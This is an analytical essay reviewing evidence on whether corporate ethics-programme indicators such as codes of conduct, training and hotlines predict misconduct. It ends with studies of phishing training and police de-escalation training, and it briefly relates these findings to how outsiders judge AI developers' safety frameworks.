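# Do policies, training and hotlines predict conduct and safety? The evidence from ethics programmes and its use in judging AI developers

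## What process indicators are and what it takes for one to predict conduct

An ethics programme is the set of codes, training, reporting channels, monitoring and discipline by which an organisation tries to prevent misconduct. Most large companies have one. Prosecutors, regulators and investors who need to judge a company can seldom watch how its staff behave, so they often look at the programme instead. They ask whether the company has a code of conduct and a hotline for reporting wrongdoing, and how many employees finished the training. These are process indicators, meaning signs of what an organisation has set up or does. Outcomes are what people ultimately care about, such as fraud, injuries, deaths or pollution. Developers of advanced AI systems now publish similar documents, called safety frameworks, on how they will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks from their models,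 and outsiders judge the developers partly by these documents.

Judging organisations by process makes sense only if those that have a given indicator go on to behave better than those that lack it. Nobody can tell whether they do by reading the documents. This may hold for some indicators but not others, and an indicator that once predicted conduct well may stop doing so.

### Structure, process and outcome

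The vocabulary comes from medicine. In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, first published in 1966, Donabedian (2005) distinguished three things an assessor can examine. Structure is the setting of care, including the institution's buildings, equipment, staff qualifications and organisation. Process is what the staff do for the patient, such as taking a full history and ordering the right tests. Outcome is what happens to the patient in terms of recovery, restored function and survival.

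Donabedian regarded outcomes as the "ultimate validators" of quality, but he explained why assessors often rely on structure and process instead. Many things besides care affect whether a patient recovers. Some outcomes take decades to appear, too late for someone who needs a judgement now. And a high death rate does not show where the fault lies. The same problems arise in judging companies, and people who commit fraud also try to hide it.

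Structure is the easiest of the three to observe, but its link to outcomes is often the least certain. Two studies of general practice that Donabedian reviewed found better care where doctors had access to laboratory equipment and ran an appointment system. They found no relation between the quality of care and owning an X-ray machine or belonging to a professional association. It would have been hard to guess beforehand which of these mattered.

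Donabedian proposed thinking of a chain, in which each step results from the one before and is the means to the next, and checking every link. For a hotline, the company might set up a number, employees learn of it, someone who sees a fraud calls, someone else investigates, managers stop the fraud and discipline those responsible, and other employees take note. A rater who records only that the number exists assumes that the other five steps happen. Donabedian warned that a causal inference gets weaker the more links the assessor skips.

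For a company, the term "process indicator" covers both structure and process in Donabedian's sense, since a written code is closer to structure and an investigation is closer to process. It is more useful to ask how far the evidence goes. It can show that a process exists on paper, that people take part in it, or that it changes what happens. For a course on bribery, evidence of existence is that the course is in the company's catalogue, evidence of use is that 95% of staff have completed it, and evidence of effect is that staff who took it pay fewer bribes than they otherwise would have. Companies often present evidence of use as evidence of effect. In a survey of compliance officers cited by Soltes (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs*, half of the responding firms used completion rates to measure how effective their training was. Soltes compares this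 to judging a teacher by the share of exam papers that students hand back.

Evidence of use can also mislead, because it usually comes from the organisation's own records, which may be wrong. Donabedian asked whether an assessor who works from medical files is rating the care or the file. He cited a hospital whose pathologist reported an overgrowth of the womb lining in 60 to 65% of tissue samples from one common procedure. An outside investigator found that the true figure was between 5 and 8%.

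### Where the standard checklist came from

The list of things outsiders look for in a company is largely American and comes from criminal sentencing. In the 1970s and 1980s a series of scandals, several involving defence firms that had defrauded the US government, led defence contractors to agree on internal rules for preventing and reporting misconduct. The US Sentencing Commission, the federal agency that writes guidelines for judges, was then working out how to punish organisations. *The History of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, by Jackson and Grilli, reports that no witness at the Commission's first hearing on this, in June 1986, suggested a lighter sentence for a company that already had a compliance programme. The idea came up at hearings two years later, and the Commission liked it. By the final hearing, in December 1990, most witnesses supported it and believed that credit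 for good programmes would deter crime.

The guidelines took effect on 1 November 1991. They combine a stick, in the form of heavy fines, with a carrot: a convicted organisation that had an effective programme at the time of the offence can pay much less, in some instances by as much as 95%, as Soltes reports. The guidelines also give credit for reporting the offence, cooperating and accepting responsibility. In the wording that the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guideline Standards for Compliance* (1998) preserves, an effective programme is one that the organisation has "reasonably designed, implemented, and enforced" so that it will generally prevent and detect crime. At a minimum the organisation had to take seven steps:

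1. set standards and procedures for employees to follow;
2. put specific senior people in charge of compliance;
3. keep people with a known inclination to break the law out of positions of discretion;
4. communicate the standards to staff, for instance through training;
5. monitor and audit conduct, and give employees a way to report crimes without fear of retribution;
6. enforce the standards consistently through discipline;
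7. respond to any offence and act to prevent another.

In 2004 the Commission moved these criteria from the commentary into their own guideline and tightened them. The changes included requiring training, extending it to the upper levels of the organisation, and asking companies to promote a culture that encourages ethical conduct (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022, *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*).

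In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on corporate governance and financial reporting. It requires companies with publicly traded securities to have a system for handling concerns about dubious financial practices. Hotlines spread quickly afterwards.

When prosecutors decide whether to charge a company, they consider its programme, among other things. They ask three questions, which Peterson, a legal editor, takes from a guide by the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission: is the programme well designed, does the company apply it in good faith, and does it work? A reader can partly answer the first from documents. The second concerns the gap between formal rules and daily practice, which researchers call decoupling, and the third concerns the programme's effect. In 2017 the Justice Department's fraud section published a long list of more detailed questions.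 It did not define a satisfactory answer, but Soltes notes that many firms treated the list as a handbook anyway. Firms are hardly better placed than prosecutors to judge whether a programme works. In another survey he cites, 70% of firms tried to measure their programme's impact, and only half of those were reasonably confident that they were measuring it properly.

Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's current guidelines, *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), a failure to prevent the offence in question does not necessarily mean that a programme is ineffective in general. This is fair, since no programme stops every crime, but it also means that a single case cannot show whether a programme works. To determine that, a judge would need to know how often companies with such a programme offend compared with similar companies without one, and a court case is poorly suited to establishing that.

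### Predicting conduct and changing it

Predictive validity is how well an indicator measured now forecasts an outcome measured later. A process's causal effect is the difference between the misconduct that occurs with it and the misconduct that would have occurred without it. Nobody observes what would have happened without the process, which is why, Soltes says, people often regard measuring a whole programme's effectiveness as infeasible.

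A process indicator can predict conduct without affecting it. Suppose that conscientious managers set up hotlines, careless managers do not, and no employee ever calls. A hotline would then be a good predictor of clean conduct but would have no effect on it. An investor could use hotlines to choose between companies. A regulator who made every company install one would not improve conduct, and the investor could no longer use hotlines to tell companies apart. A measure can also prevent harm without being a useful predictor. Brakes prevent many accidents, but since every car has them, their presence doesn't help predict which drivers will crash.

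The most common problem in comparing organisations with and without a programme is a selection effect, a correlation that arises because the organisations that adopted the programme already differed from those that did not. This can make a programme look better than it is, for example if conscientious managers are more likely to adopt one and would have had less misconduct anyway. It can also make a programme look worse than it is, because companies in risky lines of business have more reason to spend on compliance. Soltes notes that some firms in heavily regulated industries such as finance and energy spend many times the average.

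According to the Sentencing Commission, federal courts sentenced 4,946 organisations between fiscal years 1992 and 2021. Of these, 89.6% had no compliance programme, and only 11 organisations earned the sentencing reduction for an effective one. Grilli and colleagues suggest that the lack of an effective programme may therefore contribute to prosecution. But the data cover only offenders, and testing whether lacking a programme predicts crime also requires the share of comparable law-abiding organisations that lack one. Of the sentenced organisations, 70.4% had fewer than 50 employees, and many honest businesses of that size presumably have no hotline or compliance officer. If nine in ten of them have no programme, the 89.6% is what one would expect if programmes made no difference. Prosecutors' discretion also distorts the data, because a company with a convincing programme may escape charges,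 and so never appear in them, even if its employees broke the law.

Misconduct can also lead a company to set up a programme. Courts have ordered 19.5% of the organisations sentenced since fiscal year 2000 to set up a compliance programme, and Soltes counts 530 such orders between 2002 and 2016. A researcher who compared companies at the end of that period would find programmes at many proven offenders, and might conclude that programmes do harm. Measuring the indicator before the outcome avoids this mistake, but a company's past offences may still explain both its programme and its later conduct.

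Researchers usually count only recorded violations, and a better programme records more of the violations that occur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employees of a company commit 100 violations in one year and the company catches 20. It opens a hotline, and the next year employees commit 80 violations and the company catches 40. Misconduct has fallen by a fifth, but the official count has doubled. This detection bias makes raw hotline statistics very hard to interpret. As Soltes points out, more calls can mean more wrongdoing or more employees who are comfortable calling, and fewer calls can mean less wrongdoing or a hotline that people don't know about or don't trust. He proposes comparing call volumes while holding constant the number of employees, the accessibility of the hotline and other things that affect how readily people call. That helps, but his model of training still includes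 only incidents the firm knows about, and he concedes that the measure is less informative where a firm is poor at finding violations.

### Presence, absence and a live test

Even with perfect outcome data, an indicator can predict very little. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 firms will commit a serious offence in the coming years and the other 900 will stay clean. Of the clean firms, 98% have a hotline, as do 96% of the offenders. Someone also tests every firm, for instance by submitting a trial report and checking whether anybody deals with it. Firms without a hotline fail the test. Of the clean firms, 80% pass, compared with 50% of the offenders.

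| What the rater learns | Clean firms | Offenders | Share that will offend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| The firm has a hotline | 882 | 96 | 9.8% |
| The firm has no hotline | 18 | 4 | 18% |
| The firm passes the live test | 720 | 50 | 6.5% |
| The firm fails the live test | 180 | 50 | 21.7% |

Learning that a firm has a hotline lowers the probability of an offence only from 10% to 9.8%. Learning that it has none raises the probability to 18%, but only 22 firms in 1,000 lack one, and they include just 4 of the 100 offenders. The live test predicts offences better because firms differ more in their results on it. A pass lowers the probability to 6.5%, a failure raises it to 21.7%, and half of all offenders fail.

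The test still cannot settle whether a particular firm will offend, because most of the firms that fail it do not offend and 50 offenders pass. It is also less useful as a warning when offending is rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 firms were going to offend and the pass rates for each group stayed the same, a failed test would raise the estimated probability that a firm will offend from 1% to about 2.5%. That increase is real, but a rater would have to follow a very large number of firms to confirm it.

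The mere presence of training is a weak indicator mainly because nearly every firm has it, and the particular figures matter little. The Journal of Accountancy's *Highlights of ethics research* (2014) summarises a 2010 survey of ethics and compliance officers that found ethics training at 98% of large US corporations. Suppose that 98% of the 1,000 imaginary firms have training and, as the best case for the indicator, that all 20 firms without it are offenders. The other 980 firms then include 80 offenders. So with adoption at 98%, the probability that a firm with training is an offender is 8.2% at best, against 10% for a firm about which the rater knows nothing.

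The survey probably overstates how common training was, because its respondents belonged to a professional association for ethics officers, and a company that employs an ethics officer is likely to have a programme. Sampling bias less easily explains the spread of hotlines over time. About half of US businesses had an anonymous hotline in a 1999 survey, against 95% in 2010, and the Journal of Accountancy attributes the rise mainly to Sarbanes-Oxley and the sentencing guidelines. A hotline could still have helped an outsider tell careful firms from careless ones in 1999, but it was of little use for this by 2010, when nearly every business had one.

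## Codes of conduct and written policies

A code of conduct is a formal document that sets out how a company's managers and employees should treat one another, the company and outsiders, on matters such as gifts, conflicts of interest and confidential information. Codes, like hotlines, have become more common. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) cites a 2004 study that found codes at 52.5% of the world's 200 largest companies. *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents* (Kaptein, 2009) reports that the accounting firm KPMG found them at 87% of a similar group by 2008. Having a code therefore distinguishes a company less, but differences between codes, and in how companies use them, could still matter.

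### How a code is supposed to work

Suppose a supplier offers a purchasing manager a weekend trip. The company's code can change her answer only if it covers the trip and she has read it and understood that it applies. She must also expect consequences for breaking it and think of it before she accepts.

Researchers often don't even check whether a code contains the rule they are studying. Kaptein and Schwartz mention a study that tested whether codes improve social diversity without checking whether the codes mentioned diversity. Employees may also not have read the code, even if the company sent it to all of them. Kohut and Corriher found in 1994 that codes had no significant effect, and thought this was because companies had hardly communicated them.

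Employees who know that a code exists may not know what is in it. Adams, Tashchian and Shore surveyed 766 working Americans, of whom 465 worked for a company with a code. Many could not recall anything specific in the code beyond a general instruction to be honest. Yet people at companies with codes described their workplaces as more ethical than people at companies without them did. If the codes caused this difference, their detailed rules are unlikely to be the reason. The codes may have signalled that the company cares about ethics, or the difference may be a selection effect.

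A 1982 experiment by Ford and colleagues shows that a manager's influence can outweigh a clear rule. Participants imagined that their manager had made a large error in a report, which made a break-even project look very profitable. The manager asked them to sign his version and destroy the correct figures. One group learned that the company's code had no provision for this situation. The other learned that the code gave amnesty to an employee who told the manager's superior the truth. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3%. Ford and colleagues concluded that codes are not very effective, but Kaptein and Schwartz reply that the experiment shows only that a manager's influence is stronger. Under either interpretation, the code is of little help in predicting conduct. In another exercise with students, by Laczniak and Inderrieden, codes seemed to have an effect only when they were backed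 by sanctions.

Laboratory studies make the last step, recalling the rule at the right moment, the easiest. Hegarty and Sims had 165 business students make a series of decisions about paying kickbacks. Those who had received a letter from the company president supporting ethical behaviour acted more ethically than those whose letter did not mention the subject. But they saw the letter shortly before they decided, whereas an employee may have signed the code years earlier and be under pressure to meet a sales target.

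Ladd objected to the whole chain in 1985, arguing that people inclined to cheat will ignore a code and decent people already know what to do. But decent people may not know whether a supplier's dinner is acceptable, or at what value a gift becomes a bribe, and a clear rule can help them. Still, the objection suggests that codes should do more to prevent careless or ambiguous misconduct than deliberate fraud, which is often what outsiders worry about most.

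### Why 79 studies disagree

Kaptein and Schwartz collected 79 empirical studies of whether codes work and sorted them by result.

| Finding | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Significant positive relationship | 35% |
| Weak positive relationship | 16% |
| Mixed results | 14% |
| No significant relationship | 33% |
| Negative relationship | one study |

About half the studies found at least some benefit, but this does not mean that a code has an even chance of working. The tally gives a classroom exercise the same weight as a survey of thousands of employees, and a study that found no significant relationship may have been too small to detect one. The sorting is also rough. Mathews's 1987 study appears under three of the headings, and a survey of corporate controllers and management accountants is listed among the positive findings, though Kaptein and Schwartz write elsewhere in the article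 that its respondents saw no improvement in behaviour from adopting a code.

In the one negative result, from the Ethics Resource Center in 1994, employees at companies with only a code had a worse view of ethics in their workplace. Employees at companies that also had training and an ethics office had a better view.

Kaptein and Schwartz attribute the disagreement mainly to researchers studying different things. Some defined a code as a list of specific rules, others as a statement of values. Some asked whether codes reduce fraud, others whether they improve a company's reputation, and a code could do one without the other. Researchers who test codes against a more ambitious aim are more likely to conclude that codes fail. The samples ranged from one company to 650. Most of the studies (83%) took place in the United States, and many used business students.

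Studies of students tended to give more negative results than studies of managers and employees. Questionnaires gave more positive results than other methods, especially when the questions were directly about whether codes work. In a 1980 survey, 91% of managers said they were satisfied with their own company's code. Bowman asked one person at each of 650 companies whether the company's code helped to ensure sound conduct, and the answers were favourable. Such surveys measure people's opinions of codes, and a manager who helped to write one is poorly placed to judge how much fraud it prevented.

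Of the 79 studies, 61% relied on people's perceptions of what happens in practice. Only four used more or less objective data, such as civil actions or the scale of misconduct. Very few followed the same organisation over time. One that did, by Kaptein and Wempe, found that damage to company vehicles at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport fell by 25% in the six months after the airport introduced a code. Vehicle damage is at least a measure of conduct, but the study covers a single airport, and anything else that changed there in those six months could also explain the fall.

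### What the meta-analyses add

A meta-analysis combines the sizes of the effects found in many studies, usually giving more weight to larger studies, which avoids the crudest problem with counting results. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) is a meta-analysis of more than 30 years of research into why people make unethical choices at work. It treated the existence of a code and its enforcement as separate variables. The existence of a code had no detectable relationship with unethical choices, but people made fewer unethical choices where the company enforced its code.

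Schell-Busey (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. She found that codes and supporting measures, such as enforcement and backing from top management, have a positive and statistically significant effect on ethical decision-making and behaviour.

Schell-Busey and Kish-Gephart and colleagues disagree less than it seems, since they agree about enforcement and differ only on what a code does by itself. Part of the difference is probably due to the outcomes they studied. Schell-Busey included moral judgements, meaning whether people consider an act wrong, as well as intentions and behaviour, while Kish-Gephart and colleagues focused on choices. A code can more easily teach someone that a kickback is wrong than stop him from taking one. The samples also differ, because Schell-Busey analysed the conduct of companies as well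 as individuals and included criminological research on regulatory violations. Her main conclusion covers codes together with their supports, so it does not estimate the effect of a code alone.

"Significant" also means only that an effect is unlikely to be zero. One set of studies can show a small positive average and another no detectable effect without contradiction, and either result would give an outsider little basis for judgement. Pooling studies leaves selection effects in place and only makes the estimate of the distorted result more precise. *The Ethics of Codes of Ethics*, a thesis at the Australian National University, describes many of the primary studies as poor in quality.

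### Content, communication and the example of managers

Kaptein studied what makes some codes more effective than others. He had a professional interest in the answer, as he was also a director at KPMG Integrity and had helped more than 40 companies develop codes. His questionnaire went to 3,075 Americans, chosen to represent organisations with more than 200 employees, and 2,390 returned it. They reported how often in the past 12 months they had seen, or had first-hand knowledge of, 15 kinds of misconduct by employees or managers. The average was 1.40 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always).

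Employees who said their organisation had a code reported less misconduct. The difference was about 0.17 points on the five-point scale, and having a code accounted for about 2% of the variation between respondents. Kaptein regards this as a maximum. He asked employees whether they knew of a code, so a company that had written one without telling its employees would usually have counted as having none.

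Other factors were more strongly related to misconduct. In the table, a correlation of −1 would mean a perfect linear relationship in which misconduct falls as the factor rises, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| What employees reported | Correlation with observed misconduct |
|---|---|
| A code exists | −0.15 |
| The company communicates about it often | −0.17 |
| The code covers many issues | −0.30 |
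| Information about it is accessible, clear and useful | −0.39 |
| Senior managers support it in practice | −0.47 |
| Local managers support it in practice | −0.52 |

Together these factors accounted for about 31% of the variation, or 32% in the published version (Kaptein 2011, *Toward Effective Codes*). Where employees rated both senior and local managers in the lowest quarter, none of the other factors was significantly related to misconduct. A long, well-publicised code apparently made no difference if managers ignored it.

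This fits the chain of steps well, but the size of the correlations for managers is hard to trust. The same employees rated their managers, on statements such as that they would never authorise illegal conduct to meet business goals, and reported how much misconduct they had seen, including misconduct by managers. An employee who has watched her supervisor falsify an expense claim will rate the supervisor poorly and also report misconduct, whatever the supervisor has done about the code. Kaptein accepts that observed misconduct could affect employees' ratings of their managers but thinks this is not very likely. It seems quite likely to affect at least their answers about managers' integrity.

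He also found that, when the model included all the factors, having a code and communicating about it were often associated with slightly more misconduct. He suggests that a code on its own can be counterproductive, or that it makes employees better at noticing wrongdoing. Neither explanation deserves much confidence. Nobody can rate how clearly a company explains a code it doesn't have, so it is unclear what it means to compare companies with and without codes while holding clarity constant.

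### An experiment on code design

Surveys like this one cannot separate the effect of a code from the effect of the kind of company that has it, but random assignment can. In early 2015 researchers invited 4,659 managers of one European multinational to take part in an experiment, and 1,005 (about 22%) did. The researchers assigned 95 of them to read no code. The other 910 each read one of ten versions of a one-page code for a fictitious company and then did a short exercise on it. The versions presented the same rules differently. Some had pictures of good or bad behaviour, some had examples, some had a foreword that stressed either values or sanctions, and some left less room for discretion.

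The managers then considered four temptations, including accepting a business partner's ticket to a Formula One race and warning a friend to sell shares before bad results came out. They rated how likely they would be to do each, for a total score between 4 (least unethical) and 24. Managers who had read a code averaged 6.6, compared with 7.6 for those who had not.

Because the experiment chose at random which managers read a code, it is better evidence of causation than any comparison between companies. But the control group's employer already had rules covering the same four situations, and the experimental codes drew on those rules. The one-point difference therefore shows the effect of reminding managers of such rules just before they answered. The experiment does not show whether the effect would last until the next race weekend.

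The experiment was too small to rank the designs. The researchers concluded that the design of a code matters, rather than its mere existence, because some versions differed significantly from no code and others did not. But the foreword about values lowered the score by 1.09 points, which was significant, and the one about sanctions lowered it by 0.98, which was not. Those effects are too similar to show that one works and the other doesn't. All ten versions had a lower average score than no code, and the best and worst differed by about one point. With roughly 90 managers per version and answers this scattered, chance alone would be expected to produce a gap of about that size between ten equally effective codes. Clear limits and positive pictures did best and may well help.

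### The trouble with the outcomes

The experiment measured what managers said they would do in an imagined case, where neither honesty nor dishonesty had consequences for them. Many people know which answer looks better. The researchers adjusted for respondents' tendency to present themselves favourably, but such adjustments are imperfect. Intentions and behaviour may also respond to different things. Kish-Gephart and colleagues were surprised to find that several of the factors they examined predicted unethical behaviour better than they predicted unethical intentions. They suggest that some misconduct is more impulsive than calculated. If so, people will often act before they stop to remember a rule.

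Employees have a reason to conceal their own misconduct, so Kaptein asked them about their colleagues' instead. This reduces the incentive to lie but introduces other errors. Twenty people in an open-plan office may all report the same incident, while nobody sees a fraud that one accountant commits alone. Training on a code may also teach employees to recognise misconduct they used to overlook, which would increase reports even if conduct had not changed.

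Recorded violations come closest to what regulators want to know, and codes have predicted them poorly. Mathews compared the civil actions that four federal agencies took against several hundred US manufacturers between 1973 and 1980. Companies with codes did slightly better, but not significantly so. McKendall and colleagues found that codes did not lead to fewer violations of health and safety rules. Official records have the detection problems described earlier, and Kaptein and Schwartz point out that a company under threat of legal action has an extra reason to write a code, which could hide a real benefit.

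Kaptein objects that both studies left out how managers embedded the code, which might have separated the effective codes from the rest. This is a fair point for a manager who wants a code to work, but it does not help a rater who has only the document. The rater needs to know whether companies with codes break the law less often than companies without them, and these two studies give no good reason to think they do.

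### Is a code needed anyway?

Defenders of codes can accept most of this. Kaptein calls having a code "just a first step" and denies that his results are a reason to abolish codes. The CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, describes codes as reference points and reminders that do little unless the company enforces them. On this view, enforcement depends on having a code. A company that disciplines someone for accepting a gift needs a rule to point to, and employees will find the punishment arbitrary if there was none. Testing a code without enforcement would then not show how much it contributes when it is enforced.

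The argument is convincing for rules that a company has to invent, such as a limit on the value of gifts. It is weaker for theft or fraud, which a company can punish whether or not a code forbids them. It is also a reason to write codes rather than a reason to treat them as evidence of conduct, because a company can have a code without enforcing it. An AI developer can likewise publish a safety framework without enforcing it.

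An outsider would learn more from how a company applies its code, such as whether it has disciplined senior people under it and how often it grants exceptions. Before Enron, the American energy company, collapsed, its directors waived parts of its code of ethics so that the chief financial officer could profit from transactions involving the company. Schell-Busey notes that it is debatable whether the waiver encouraged the illegal conduct that followed. Even so, it would have given a rater reason to look more closely, and a rater who checked only whether Enron had a code would have missed it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has since required public companies to disclose whether they have a code and any waivers for senior management.

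## Ethics and compliance training

Companies train employees to make sure they know and follow the code. A new purchasing manager might read slides on gifts and conflicts of interest, answer ten questions and click to confirm that she has understood. What the company can infer about her later conduct depends on what it measures.

### Four things to measure

Completion is whether an employee finished the course. Knowledge is whether she can say that the code forbids a free weekend trip from a supplier. Intention is what she says she would do if offered one, and conduct is whether she turns it down when the offer comes, perhaps two years later. She may finish the course without reading it, know the rule without meaning to keep it, or mean to keep it and then accept the trip.

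Companies usually measure training by completion because the data takes almost no effort to collect. The software that delivers the course also records who finished, and the company can show the figure to an auditor or a prosecutor. Measuring knowledge takes a proper test, and measuring intention takes a survey that employees answer honestly. Measuring the effect on conduct is harder still.

But completion is also the weakest of the four, because it mostly shows how persistently a company reminded its staff to do the training. Both careless and careful companies can reach 98% this way.

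Researchers have often measured something close to knowledge rather than behaviour. *Can Ethics Be Taught?*, an article from Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, reports that Rest and Thoma reviewed 55 studies of ethics education, all of which used the same questionnaire on moral reasoning. Students improved significantly in 25 of the studies, but better reasoning on a questionnaire does not necessarily lead to better behaviour at work.

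### A securities exam with less ethics in it

The strongest study with recorded misconduct as its outcome, *Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020), examined American investment advisers using a change to a licensing exam called the Series 66. People who already sell securities take the exam to qualify as advisers, on average after five years in the industry. The rules and ethics part covers matters such as when an adviser may take possession of a client's money and the duty to put the client's interests first. The technical part covers investments and markets, including topics such as financial ratios and the internal rate of return (NASAA, *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline*, 2011).

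Until the end of 2009, 80% of the questions were about rules and ethics and 20% were technical. From 1 January 2010 the split was 50-50. Sutherland (2020), in *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least*, explains that the change was a response to calls for more technical training. Because that reason was unrelated to advisers' conduct, researchers can use the change as a natural experiment and treat it a little like random assignment. If regulators had cut the ethics questions because advisers were already behaving better, the comparison would be much harder to interpret.

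Kowaleski and colleagues compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same location and year but had passed different versions of the exam. Advisers in one branch probably have the same managers and similar sales targets, so these can't easily explain a difference in their conduct. The researchers also adjusted for experience, which could explain a difference because advisers who passed the old exam had generally qualified earlier.

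They measured conduct mainly with BrokerCheck, a public database of customer complaints, arbitrations, regulatory actions, dismissals, bankruptcies and court proceedings. Their data covered nearly 1.2 million financial representatives and advisers between 2007 and 2017. About 8% of people in these jobs have misconduct on their record, ranging from failing to tell a customer about a risk to theft.

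Advisers who had passed the exam with more ethics in it were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct in any given year.

To check whether these advisers simply knew the rules better, Kowaleski and colleagues looked separately at 18,754 incidents of theft, fraud and deceit, which anyone should recognise as wrong whichever exam they took, and still found the difference. They conclude that the exam affected what advisers regarded as acceptable, and that neither knowledge of specific rules nor a change in who chose to qualify fully explains the result.

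This partly answers Ladd's objection that dishonest people ignore rules and decent people don't need them. The extra ethics questions seem to have reduced even obvious wrongdoing. But, as Ladd would have expected, they had little or no effect on advisers who had committed misconduct in their previous role. The least experienced advisers responded most. At firms where misconduct was common, advisers often behaved the same whichever exam they had taken, as Walsh reports in *Can ethics be taught?*, an MIT business school article with the same title as the study.

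The researchers also found that advisers who had passed the old exam were the most likely to leave Wells Fargo after it came out in 2016 that the bank had opened millions of fake accounts to meet sales targets. Across the industry, departures of such advisers in one year predicted a scandal at the firm in the next. These departures could be a better warning sign for outsiders than any training record, because they depend on what employees saw inside the firm. But Walsh puts the difference at only 6.5%, so it would be a weak signal at any single firm.

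### How far the exam result carries

The study compares advisers whose licensing exam had more ethics content with those whose exam had less. Every adviser had to answer some ethics questions, so the result doesn't estimate the effect of introducing training at a company that had none. The exam also differs from a typical compliance course because candidates who fail it can't become advisers, which gives them a strong reason to study. An employee taking an annual online course may only have a reason to finish it.

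Nobody assigned the exams at random, either. Advisers who qualified after 2009 started work after the financial crisis and may have differed from earlier ones in ways that the adjustments missed. Some misconduct never reaches the database, although this matters less when the researchers compare colleagues in the same branch, whose misconduct was probably about equally likely to be discovered. The new exam may also have had benefits that the study didn't measure. Sutherland points out that advisers with more technical training might give their clients better recommendations.

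A reduction of a quarter is large for a regulator deciding what to put in an exam, but it helps much less in judging a single firm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm with 1,000 advisers would have 10 cases of misconduct a year if all of them had taken the new exam, and 7.5 if all had taken the old one. Chance alone often moves such a count by about three in either direction. An outsider who saw eight cases in a year could not tell which exam the advisers had taken, and one who knew the exam could not confidently predict whether the firm would have more cases than its neighbour.

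### A single session at a bank

The evidence for ordinary workplace training is weaker. In *Is Formal Ethics Training Merely Cosmetic?* (2014), Warren, Gaspar and Laufer surveyed employees of a bank before and after it introduced formal ethics training. Two years after a single session, employees reported less unethical behaviour around them, stronger intentions to behave ethically and a better opinion of how the bank handled ethics than they had before the training. They also attached more importance to the bank's stated values at first, but this gain didn't last.

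The effects lasted surprisingly long for one session, and they faded in a surprising order. If training worked by instilling values, we would expect the reported behaviour to slip back once the values did.

However, other changes at the bank in those years could have produced the same pattern, and employees who have taken ethics training know which answers their employer would like. Employees getting better at noticing misconduct can't explain the result, because they would then have reported more of it.

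### Phishing, where researchers can see every failure

A phishing email is a fraudulent message meant to get someone to click a link or give away a password. Falling for one isn't unethical, but companies train staff to avoid it much as they train them to avoid bribery. Phishing is also easier to study because researchers can send the emails themselves and record who clicks. Nobody has to report anything, so the detection bias that affects other studies mostly disappears.

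Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. They examined both the mandatory annual cybersecurity course and embedded training, which appears on the screen when someone falls for a simulated email.

UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that employees who had recently completed the annual course were not significantly less likely to fall for the phishing emails. This comes close to a direct test of whether course completion predicts conduct. Because the course was compulsory, the result mainly compares people who took it recently with people who took it longer ago, and it can't show how staff who had never taken it would do. Still, a manager who looked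 up the completion dates would have learned little about who would click.

Only people who click see embedded training, so a simple comparison would show that employees who had seen it were worse at spotting phishing than those who hadn't, even if the training helped them. Ho and colleagues therefore randomly assigned staff to five groups, each of which saw something different after clicking. According to Slashdot, the average improvement was 1.7%. The study covered many employees and ten campaigns, so a small sample does not plausibly explain such a small improvement.

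Inattention probably explains much of this result. Dameff and Mirian's (2025) conference slides, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, list among their main lessons that people don't spend time on the training. The trial is therefore weak evidence about training that people actually absorb, and the researchers limit their conclusion to training "as commonly deployed today", as quoted in HR Reporter's *Cybersecurity training fails to stop phishing*. But a company's records usually describe training of this common kind.

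In an earlier experiment with even less encouraging results, *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. They found that embedded training did not make employees more resilient to phishing and could even make them more susceptible. Perhaps people who clicked on a bad link and got a friendly lesson concluded that the company would catch such mistakes. But when employees could report suspicious emails, they collectively alerted the company to new phishing campaigns quickly, and they kept reporting over long periods.

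That second finding makes sense given how phishing does harm. If each of 100 employees has a 10% chance of clicking on an email, at least one of them will almost certainly click, even if training cuts each person's chance to 8%. But a single early report may be enough for the company to block the email for everyone else.

### Police officers and the use of force

Training for the police in Louisville, Kentucky, had a much larger effect. The course teaches officers to calm encounters with people who may be in a mental health crisis and are unarmed or have a weapon other than a gun. Arnold Ventures' *You Can Call Me V* describes the model at the centre of the course, which teaches officers to think a situation through instead of rushing in. Arnold Ventures funded research on the course.

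The criminologist Robin Engel had already seen good results from this training at the University of Cincinnati's police department, where officers' attitudes changed and they said they used the techniques more often. Many companies would have stopped evaluating at that point and reported a success, but Engel was not satisfied because she still lacked rigorous evidence of what the training did in practice.

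Engel and colleagues ran a stepped-wedge trial in Louisville. In this design, groups receive the training one after another, in random order, until all have had it, and those still waiting serve as a comparison. The trial covered the department's nine patrol divisions between January 2018 and April 2020, according to CrimeSolutions' *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-Escalation Training*.

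| Outcome in Louisville | Reduction associated with the training |
|---|---|
| Incidents in which officers used force | 28% |
| Injuries to citizens | 26% |
| Injuries to officers | 36% |

The Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) developed the course and publicises these figures, but it took no part in the research. Engel says the reductions were larger than changes in arrests would explain.

The trial's results call for caution because it randomised only nine divisions. A stepped-wedge trial also has more trained officers towards its end than at its beginning, so a general decline in the use of force could look like an effect of training if the analysis did not adjust for it. Police departments usually count uses of force from officers' own reports, and officers who have just learned to avoid force may be more reluctant to record it. Under-reporting is less likely to be the whole explanation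 because injuries also fell, and an injury is harder to leave out of the record than a shove.

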